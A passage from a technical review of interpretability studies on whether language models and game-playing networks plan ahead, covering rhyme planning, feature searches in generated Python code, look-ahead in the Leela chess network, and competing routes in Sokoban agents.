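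This is good evidence that the model copies something from the rhyming word to the line break and uses it later, but weaker evidence that the model has chosen its own rhyme by then. The heads may just pass on the sound of "dread", and the model may settle on "bed" only when it reaches the last word. In that case, an edit at the line break has much the same problem as an edit at the rhyming word, because it changes which sound the model tries to match. Ma and Rui scored only the final word, so their test doesn't show whether the rest of the line prepared for it. Their prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so those words couldn't change.

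The rhyming word also remains available as a backup. *What's the plan?* prevented later positions in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the rhyming word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well unless both were blocked, which may be why, in the table, replacing the line break alone had less effect than replacing the rhyming word.

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, the rhyme that a probe can read at the line break may just be the sound of the rhyming word, which the line break picks up but later positions don't use. Gemma 3 models can also carry information about the rhyme without using it. The probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, by 0.11 in the 1B model and 0.38 in the 27B model, but only the 27B model's rhymes depended on the information at the line break.

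In a much larger test of small models, Jacopin steered three models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters at a line break and sampled 8,640 lines, including some from unedited runs. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The edit strongly affected the next token and then wore off, so a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme.

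That failure could have been due to poorly chosen features, so Jacopin also replaced the whole activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with the one from a second prompt. Up to that point, the two prompts differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The second prompt's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The two activations differed, so the line break held some trace of the rhyming word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme. This result agrees with what Nainani and colleagues found in a model of the same family and size, and it doesn't depend on a dictionary of features.

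### Whether the words in between suit the rhyme

The best evidence for planning in *What's the plan?* comes from a different test, which examines the words before the rhyme. After a first line that ended in "brick", Gemma 2 9B might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line and the final word, then have the same model continue from "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has a first line to rhyme with. If it still tends to write "trick" or another word with that sound, the earlier words in the second line must make that ending likely.

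To estimate chance, the researchers counted how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other rhyme groups. All 23 models regenerated the correct rhyme more often than chance. When steered towards a new rhyme, the models regenerated it about as often as they normally regenerated the original one. An edit that only changed which sound the model looked up at the end of the line would not have this effect, so the test avoids the main problem with editing the rhyming word.

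Topic remains a possible explanation. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, and so is the line after it. Given half a line about the moon, a model may well write "light" even if it wrote the original line without planning the rhyme. The chance level doesn't account for this, because the other rhyme groups have different topics. Steering makes the explanation less likely, since the original first line stays in place, but a vector averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" could still carry some of their shared meaning. A good control would have the model follow the same first lines with a sentence that doesn't have to rhyme, then regenerate the last word of that sentence. Any remaining tendency towards the rhyme would be due to topic.

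Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether a steered line suits its new rhyme, but they kept the first line. They removed the last word from each model's original second line and from its steered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. The model was about equally likely to write the new rhyme after either line. Without steering, models finished the steered lines with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The figure for the original lines was close to 100%, but it is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed.

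Both results can be true if the preparation is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the words in a steered line raise the chance of an "-ain" rhyme from 3% to 10% when the model sees only that line. A regeneration test with thousands of samples would easily detect this. But when the first line is present and a strong edit favours "-ain", the chance might be 40% after the original line and 42% after the steered one, so Hanna and Ameisen would find almost no difference. Their steering may also have been incomplete, since their rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them.

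Steering changed the middle of the line but didn't make the words there suit the new ending much better, although the larger models showed a trend in that direction. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines departed from the original earlier than lines sampled at random without steering. A change alone can satisfy Nainani and colleagues' condition on the intermediate words, but not Hanna and Ameisen's.

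How far ahead the model prepares for the rhyme also helps explain why the two studies disagree. A regeneration test removes only one word, so a model can pass it by writing a short phrase that leads to the rhyme. When *What's the plan?* steered Gemma 2 9B towards rhymes with "pain" after the "brick" line, the model's preferred ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". After "sun and", "rain" is an obvious continuation even without the first line. The model could therefore have done well on the test without using the rhyme until "enduring".

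The researchers traced this choice to two attention heads that attend to the rhyming word and the line break. Steering raised the score for "sun" minus the score for "every" from −2.6 to 5.48. Giving just these two heads the outputs they had under steering raised the difference to 4.61, achieving 89% of the full increase. Across the four couplets tested, this share ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads attend to these positions throughout the second line, but they usually have a substantial effect only towards its end.

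Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending activate and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier in the text. Amplifying these features early in the line made models rhyme more than two words too soon. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had originally rhymed, suppressing the features cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

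Both studies are therefore consistent with a model that makes little use of the rhyme for most of the line and then prepares for it over the last few words. This is backward planning, but over a much shorter distance than in the carrot couplet, where the evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku begins at the line break. Removing the last three or four words instead of one would be a simple way to measure how far back the preparation goes.

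### Planning without storing the rhyme

Ma and Rui conclude that every model except Gemma 3 27B relies on the rhyming word throughout the second line. This doesn't mean that these models can't plan.

A transformer can work out a rhyme afresh before writing each word, because attention gives every new position access to the word it has to rhyme with. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "brick" and Qwen3 32B has begun the second with "And stood for years, enduring". It could use the sound of "brick" to work out that "trick" would make a good ending, then write "every" to lead up to it. It could do all of this again at the next token. That would be backward planning from a candidate that the model recomputes each time, and replacing the activation at the line break would not reveal it.

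Ma and Rui also replaced activations at the first few words after the line break and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the models store the rhyme there, but it is consistent with the models recomputing the rhyme or choosing it later in the line. To recompute it, a model has to find the sound, find a suitable word and choose the next token in a single forward pass. A plan stored at the line break would save some of that work. But whether the model stores or recomputes the rhyme is a separate question from whether it writes towards one.

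One could test for this kind of planning by changing the rhyming word's activation while the model writes the first half of the line, then restoring it. If the model looks up the rhyme only at the end, the first half should suit the temporary rhyme no better than the original one. If it plans by looking back, the first half should suit the temporary rhyme better, and a regeneration test could measure by how much. None of these studies has run this test, so their results at the rhyming word don't settle whether the larger Qwen3 and Llama models plan over more than a few words.

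The last column of the table counts a rhyme sound as a possible target of forward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen do, even if the model hasn't chosen a word.

| Study | Model | Test | Result | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Remove features that promote a later word, in one couplet | "Habit" features matter only just before the word | None |
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steer at the end of the first line | Most models write the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme | None by itself, since the edit may change the input |
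| *What’s the plan?* | The same 23 models | Regenerate the last word without the first line | Correct rhyme more often than chance, with and without steering | Backward planning, possibly only over the last few words and partly explained by topic |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 8B and 14B | Steer rhyme features, then test whether the line suits the new rhyme | New rhyme about 40% of the time, but the line suits it no better | Forward planning at most |
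| Ma and Rui | Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B | Probe and replace activations at the line break | Rhyme readable, but only 1% to 2% of lines redirected | Later word readable |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | Replace the activation at the line break | 63% of lines redirected (48% to 78%) in five prompt pairs | Forward planning for a sound |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Replace the activation at the line break | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the edit | None at the line break |

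## Searching for plans in code when the future word is unknown

Researchers know where to look for a plan in a couplet, because the second line has to end on a rhyme. Most text has no such clue. In a computer program, the model could have chosen almost any token in advance, such as a number or a function name. Nainani and colleagues therefore built a search that starts from the finished text and checks each later token for signs that the model had prepared for it. They ran it on short Python programs written by Gemma 2 2B, the model that seemed to improvise its line about the carrot.

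### Cutting down the search

The search is for features that promote a later token. Suppressing such a feature early must also change the next token, at least one token between the next token and the later one, and the later token itself.

Testing every feature would take far too long because the model has to write the continuation again for each test. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so a 100-token prompt gives about 42.6 million combinations of feature and position. (Nainani and colleagues give 4.2 million, apparently in error.)

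They begin with one token that the model wrote, such as a comma, and look for the features that account for it. Instead of removing features one at a time, they estimate the effect of each removal from gradients. If a feature has strength $a$ and the model gives the comma probability $p$, the estimated change in $p$ is

$$-\frac{a}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|_{(1-k/10)\,a}$$

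which is the average slope at ten points between the feature's usual strength and zero, multiplied by the size of the change. Starting with the features that have the largest effects, they build the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when every other feature is at zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations. Much of the reduction is easy, because by their account only 32 features are active at each layer and position, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

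Next they keep only the features that promote a token appearing later in the program. To see what a feature promotes, they multiply its direction by the unembedding and look at the highest-scoring tokens, a method called the logit lens. They then group features at the same layer and position that promote the same later token. These clusters have about 50 features on average, so at most a few hundred clusters remain.

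The researchers then subtract a multiple of the cluster's directions from the residual stream and let the model continue. If all three changes occur and the new text makes sense, they work backwards to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the later token. Otherwise, they suppress the features just before the later token to check for improvisation. Suppressing clusters took nearly all of the project's roughly 250 GPU hours.

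### Three programs

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems with tests that check each answer. Nainani and colleagues used the first 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solved. They describe three cases of planning in detail.

| Task | Next token | Later token | Earliest feature | Program after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | comma | 1 | First layer, at "sorted" | Closes the bracket and ends |
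| Find the nth tetrahedral number | opening bracket | 2 | First layer, at "find" in the instructions | Uses a wrong recursive rule |
| Form the largest number from some digits | digits | sort | Layer 17, just before "digits" | Looks for the largest single digit |

In the sorting task, each pair holds a school subject and a mark. After writing `sorted(marks`, the model continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The "1" selects the mark because Python counts from zero. When the "1" features were suppressed, the model wrote only a closing bracket, which sorts the pairs by subject instead of by mark.

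A tetrahedral number is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The model correctly used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, but with the "2" features suppressed, it added 1 to the answer for $n-1$, which just gives $n$. In the last task, the digits 1, 2 and 3 should give 321. The model normally sorts the digits and joins them from largest to smallest, but with "sort" suppressed, its program would return 3.

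The search labelled 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model switches between planning and improvisation within a task, even from one token to the next.

Some of that switching may result from the requirement that the next token change. In the sorting task, a colon is nearly certain after `lambda x` whatever number comes later, so suppressing "1" there won't change the colon, even if the model still plans to write "1". The labels therefore depend partly on how constrained the next token is at each position.

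### When the search can't say

Nainani and colleagues exclude a case if the later token is already in the prompt, since the feature may only reflect the prompt. They also exclude cases where suppressing the feature produces nonsense, since the edit may only have disrupted the model.

One task was to find tuples whose elements are all divisible by a given number. When the model was about to write `==`, some features promoted "for", which came a few tokens later. Suppressing them removed the rest of the test and left invalid code. The case met both criteria, but "for" was already in the prompt, so the researchers labelled it "can't say". In the largest-number task, suppressing features for a later minus sign produced a long run of quotation marks. In the tetrahedral task, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model write "the" over and over, and the bracket was already in the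 prompt, so both grounds for exclusion applied.

These exclusions are sensible, but they remove many cases that matter in code. Programs often reuse names from the instructions, and a plan to call a function the user named would never count. The 13 planning tasks are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often the model plans, whether one divides by 24 or by 60.

The rule also matters for the tetrahedral example, where the main text gives "2" as the suppressed token but the appendix gives "1". If the token were "1", the case would be "can't say", because "1" is in the prompt. The appendix is probably wrong, since the program the model wrote after suppression contains "1" twice.

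### How much a first-layer feature can know

Two of the three examples rely on features in the first layer, where the model has done very little computation. These features depend on the current token and whatever one round of attention has brought in from earlier tokens, which can still be a fair amount. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely. Their combined output is roughly a weighted sum of the surrounding words. First-layer neurons can use this to detect general properties of a text, and one neuron distinguishes British spellings and place names from American ones.

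A feature at "sorted" could therefore register that the instructions contain "second", "tuple" and "list", which might in principle be enough to favour "1" as an index, though a single layer would have to do a lot to achieve this.

In the tetrahedral example, the activation at "find" can't contain a plan to write $(n+2)$ some 160 tokens later. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert programmer, then asks for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number". At "find", the model hasn't read "tetrahedral" yet, so the activation is the same for every task with the same opening, whatever the program has to calculate. Suppression there changed the program, but it must have done so in some way other than by removing such a plan.

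The tokens that a first-layer feature seems to promote are also a poor guide to what it does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the first half of the model, the tokens that a feature seemed to promote were mostly the tokens that activated it, and amplifying the feature did little to make the model write them. When the researchers strongly amplified a layer 8 feature that responded to "primary", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". So an edit to an early feature can act like an edit to the prompt. The comparison with Nainani and colleagues isn't exact, because they used MLP features and this study used residual stream features.

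The "sort" feature is more convincing. It is about two-thirds of the way through the model, at a position where the whole task is in context. Features at that depth are more likely to affect the output in the way the logit lens suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same benchmark and the base version of the same model. It searched all 26 layers and found its best features for steering towards correct and incorrect code in layers 16 and 25.

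### Removing a digit without removing a plan

Suppressing a "1" feature might make the model less likely to write "1" even if it had no plan to do so. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with six models and deleted features that each correspond to one token. Deletion usually lowered the model's score for that token, and features for numbers were among the most sensitive. Deleting a number feature changed the score by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. Deletions in early layers also disrupted the layers that followed, so the effect of suppressing a digit feature in the first layer is especially hard to interpret.

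The requirement that the next token also changes was meant to guard against this. In the sorting example, though, the three required changes amount to one, because closing the bracket removes the rest of the line, including "1". Any edit that turned the comma into a bracket would pass the test for suppression, even if it only disrupted how the model processed "sorted".

The obvious control is to suppress random clusters of the same size at the same position. Hanna and Ameisen made such a comparison for "a" and "an", but Nainani and colleagues report none. The control is especially important for their study because they tested many clusters at a range of strengths for each token. Some would pass by chance, especially when the later token is a digit or punctuation mark that is common in Python code.

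A sharper test would change the instructions to ask for a sort by the third value. The model would still need the comma, but it would have to write "2" instead of "1". If the "1" features are a plan to write "1", suppressing them should then do nothing. If suppressing them still made the model close the bracket, they weren't a plan for "1".

It is still unclear whether the "sort" feature affects "digits" through a plan or directly. Only a dot separates the two words in `digits.sort()`, so this case resembles "an accountant" more than a rhyme chosen a whole line ahead. Freezing the other features during the edit, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help settle the question. For now, "sort" is a plausible case of planning over a couple of tokens.

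### Before and after instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

| Label from the instruction-tuned model | Tasks | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All six of the base model's failures were on planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to the failures, this would happen about 1.3% of the time, so it probably isn't chance. But the planning tasks could easily have been harder. The tuned model's perfect scores can't show whether they were, because the researchers chose only tasks that it had solved. A harder problem may need a less obvious program, which gives the search more places where an edit can change the next token. Matching the two groups for difficulty, for example by how often other small models solve each task, would show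 whether planning itself is related to the failures.

When the researchers ran the search on the base model, they also found features for later tokens, sometimes the wrong ones. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula $1+2(n-1)$. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to write the correct formula. In the largest-number task, it had features for "max" instead of "sort" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the "sort" features in the tuned model produced the same wrong answer.

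Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The first of these examples has a simpler explanation. The wrong formula contains a minus sign, so making that sign unlikely rules out the formula, and the model outputs its next choice instead. This would happen whether the model had planned the minus sign in advance or would have selected it only when it got there.

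The comparison may also be biased. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) included no feature dictionaries for the tuned 2B model, so the search used the base model's dictionaries for both versions. Nainani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such dictionaries usually transfer to tuned models, but acknowledge that there may be some mismatch. A base-model dictionary is most likely to lack features for plans that exist only in the tuned model, so the search is not well suited to showing that tuning creates no new planning.

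### Plans that no single token expresses

A programmer might decide to use a formula instead of recursion before writing any code. A model could do the same, and the decision would shape the whole program without being a decision to write "2". If a feature represented "use a formula" and promoted no particular token, the search would discard it at the logit-lens step. The search also begins with the features that account for the next token, so it would miss anything the model stores purely for later, which is the clearest form of pre-caching.

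Such plans may matter more as models take on longer tasks. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes on the activations of coding agents could predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead. Such an outcome has no single token to search for. As is usual with probes, though, a successful prediction may not reflect a plan, since the state of a program already gives some indication of how later edits will turn out.

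When no single word would reveal a hidden goal, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader behaviour, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. A researcher would find a direction in activation space that corresponds to the behaviour, then work out which earlier features feed into it. This could detect a preference for formulas over recursion, but only if the researcher thought to look for one, whereas the token search takes its candidates from whatever the model wrote.

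## Testing whether a model weighs several continuations

A search that starts from the text a model wrote can't find continuations that the model prepared and then dropped. Dropped continuations matter because planning, in the fullest sense, involves choosing between options. A poet who thinks of a rhyme and writes towards it is planning the line, and is also deliberating if she tries two rhymes and keeps the better one.

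A model can represent several candidates without deliberating between them, though. After "She ordered a cup of", a model might give "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4. Its last activation then carries information about both words, but the model needn't have worked out where either would lead. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for a line it had yet to write, but a model could do this just because it is unsure how the line will end. A model can also plan with only one candidate.

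### What "weighing" has to mean

The idea that a model weighs its options combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents several continuations | Information about each one at the same moment, reaching past the next token | Uncertainty about what comes next |
| It compares them by where they lead | A score for each continuation that changes when only its consequences change | A preference for common words or familiar patterns |
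| Its choice depends on the comparison | A change to one score switches the choice | An edit that directly boosts one of the continuations |

"At the same moment" matters because researchers usually average over many prompts. If a model represents one route on half of the prompts and another on the rest, the average will contain both, even though the model never represented both at once.

### Compressing activations into codes

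Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether models represent continuations that they don't write. They trained small transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture. They then compressed activations into codes and measured how much one code reveals about another, rather than relying on probes.

The compressor is a vector-quantised autoencoder. Its encoder turns a block of activations into a short vector $r$ and picks the closest of $K$ stored vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the stored vector alone. The code is the number of the stored vector:

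$$Z = \arg\min_k \lVert r - e_k \rVert^2$$

The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose each code is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the two codes always match, one determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match three-quarters of the time, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is zero.

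In the easier of two path-finding tasks, the compressor reduced an average of 591,360 numbers per prompt, taken from all layers but the last, to one of 256 codes. The rebuilt activations had an error about 75% as large as the originals. Compression could easily remove a small feature that decides what the model writes, so low mutual information is weak evidence that the model lacks a plan. However, the method correctly ranked relationships by strength in tests on data with known mutual information.

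### How far ahead the prompt's code reaches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first measured how much information the code for the prompt shared with the code for the model's last-layer activation at each later token. They divided every result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the numbers are relative. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information was highest for the first token the model wrote and had fallen to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. A model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same rapid fall.

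In the path-finding tasks, the prompt lists connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. For example, the connections might include 1–9, 9–5 and 5–2, which give the route 1, 9, 5, 2. The short task has two intermediate points and the long task has four. In the short task, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, so the information didn't fall steadily with distance here.

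Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. They also note that the last intermediate point is less uncertain, which is a strong alternative explanation given how they built the puzzles. Only the two correct routes touch the goal, so the second intermediate point has just two candidates, and a model can find both by looking for connections that include the goal, 2, whereas the starting point has at least four connections.

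### Routes the model didn't take

Each puzzle has two correct routes, which share no intermediate points, and at least one decoy that leaves the starting point but never reaches the goal. For puzzles a model solved, the researchers measured how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct route the model didn't write and divided this by how much it revealed about a decoy. The decoy is a useful control because its connections are also in the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the model's early computation carried more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy.

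They tested models with ordinary training and models that also learned to predict the token after next.

| Task | Training | Unused route ÷ decoy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratios are good evidence that the models represented something about the unused route, but possibly much less than all of it. Suppose the second correct route is 1, 3, 7, 2. A model that marks 5 and 7 as neighbours of the goal has information about both correct routes and none about a decoy, even if it hasn't traced 7 back to the start. In the long task, the researchers averaged the information over the points on a route, so one point next to the goal could raise the average. A second kind of decoy, which connects to the goal but not to the start, would show whether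 this explains the result.

Ordinary next-token prediction could also explain why the models represent both routes. Either route is a correct answer, so if the training answers used both, the best prediction after the starting point gives some probability to 9 and some to 3, as in the "tea" and "coffee" case. The two routes are also equally long and equally correct, so there is no reason to compare them.

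For natural language, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used an eight-layer model trained on web text, but they didn't test whether it weighs several continuations. They looked for information about the next token in the model's earlier computation and found most of it in the last layers and the latest 16 tokens. They report that the first 15 of those tokens add only about 0.3, on their relative scale, to the information in the 16th. But the formula in their appendix subtracts the wrong term, so as written it measures what the 16th token adds to the other 15.

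All of these results are correlations. The researchers didn't edit any activations, so the unused routes may have had no effect on the models' output.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The causal evidence comes from networks that play games. They are not language models, but researchers can check the networks' look-ahead against the rules of the game.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible games. The researchers removed the search program and studied the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in one forward pass.

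"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each one, the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they changed one detail of the board, such as a single piece, and patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed.

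They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero usually had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

All of these tests concern a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

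### Two lines of play at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3 and each move has its own clear follow-up. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified.

For the two lines, A and B, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Leela must therefore have had information about both follow-ups in the same forward pass, and both affected its choice.

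This can happen even if no part of the network represents the two lines together. The probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Leela could score each first move by what follows it and compare the moves only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. It would still be comparing the moves by where they lead. A language model's last step works the same way.

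The scores may not reflect consequences. Leela might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces favour certain moves, without calculating what happens next, and Cruz can't rule this out. The effects were also smaller than for single lines, and each of the four groups of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 positions.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network Leela would play if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

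They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela had looked ahead, but its last layers favoured safer moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved giving up material.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had failed without the edit and failed 129 that it had solved, so the edit did more than push it towards reckless moves at random.

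Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The researchers compared these estimates themselves, using boards that arise only after each move, so the result doesn't mean that Leela compared the two positions while choosing.

Sandmann and colleagues describe the last layers as overriding the look-ahead, but one could also describe them as weighing it against caution and giving caution too much weight. Either way, finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its choice. In a language model, too, a representation of a good ending could affect the probabilities without leading the model to choose that ending.

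### Competing routes in Sokoban

Competition between candidates is clearest in agents that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Their network is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations from one move to the next and can keep developing a plan.

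*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions trace a route. The researchers then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take a long route when a short one was available.

| Intended change | Success by layer (1, 2, 3) | Success with random directions |
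|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 95%, 90%, 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56%, 73%, 81% | 4% to 32% |

These edits show that the represented route guides the agent's moves, but not that the agent evaluates routes, because they erase one route and suggest another without changing how good either looks. The evidence of evaluation is a set of examples. In one, the agent first represents a tempting route that doesn't work, then replaces it with a longer one that does. The represented routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

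In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and were more sceptical. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the agent's activations along the probe's direction changed its action as intended in 49% of cases. But they didn't find two plans at the same time or a value attached to each plan, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the best.

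A year later, a largely overlapping team found competing routes in the same network (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). This time they examined the network's channels instead of relying on probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and many channels stand for a direction of movement, so a high number on a square means a box there will go that way. Preventing these channels from carrying information between steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while doing the same to the remaining channels lowered it by 10%.

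The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers demonstrated the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they deleted the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The agent's choice therefore depends on the competition. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they trained.

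Testing whether the better route wins requires a separate level where the routes aren't equally good. The negative signals from walls are good evidence that a route's consequences affect its strength. But the strength doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the agent lost some reward for every step in training. Short routes usually win because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The agent compares routes by where they lead, but it uses a crude measure that normally gives the right answer.

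Since the network was the same one, the 2024 probes must have missed the competing routes.

### A matching test for a language model

Language models may not do the same, because their training is different. Leela learned to match the results of a search program that had already compared many lines of play, and the Sokoban agent earned rewards for solving puzzles. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what someone wrote, whether or not the writer chose well. Reinforcement learning on final answers is closer to the Sokoban agent's training, so reasoning models might be the best ones to test.

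Some experiments on language models partly test for this. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Brinkmann and others, who found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. When researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote a line that suited the new word. But that edit changed which ending the model represented. A test of weighing has to leave both endings in place and change how highly the model rates one of them.

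A simple version could use travel directions. The prompt says that a traveller can reach the museum through Alder or Birch, and that the ferry from Alder takes 20 minutes while the ferry from Birch takes 35. Everything else is equal, and the model has to name the first stop on the faster route. Since both routes reach the museum, the model can't answer by finding the only one that works.

The researchers would look for both travel times in the activations at the end of the prompt. They would then change Alder's time in those activations from 20 to 50 minutes, leaving the words and their activations unchanged. If the model compares the routes at that point, it should switch to Birch. Adding 30 minutes to both times should not change its choice. A failure to switch would prove little, because the model could still use the original times from earlier in the prompt.

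The edit might also work by making the word "Birch" more likely, regardless of the times. Asking for the slowest route would test this. If the model compares the times, it should choose Birch before the edit and Alder after it, whereas a direct boost to "Birch" would push it further toward Birch.

This would still be a small problem with both options written out in the prompt. A test closer to planning in ordinary text would require the model to come up with the candidates itself. For example, it might have to find two rhymes for a line when only one of them leaves a good rhyme for the next line.

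## Whether training only for the next token can produce planning

In pretraining, a language model only has to predict the next token of a text that someone has already finished. But people plan what they write, so working out where a sentence is going is often the best way to predict its next word. A by-product of predicting the next token may therefore be part of a plan. Two descriptions of breadcrumbs suggest that it can't be. Wu and colleagues say a model leaves them "unintentionally", because it is trained only to predict the next token, and Rofin and colleagues treat look-ahead that comes from breadcrumbs as an alternative to planning.

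### Looking ahead can pay off immediately

In the a/an prompts that Hanna and Ameisen used, 77% of the answers need "a". Suppose a model always gives "an" a probability of 0.23, whatever noun is coming. On a prompt about an accountant, its loss on the next token, "an", is 1.47. A model that predicts the likely nouns and so gives "an" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36 on that same token.

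Myopic training would therefore reinforce the "accountant" feature. At the word "is", earlier layers compute the feature and later layers use it to favour "an", so the gradient from the loss on "an" adjusts both. This requires no gradient from later positions. By favouring "an", the feature also makes "accountant" more likely to follow, because "bookkeeper" doesn't fit after "an".

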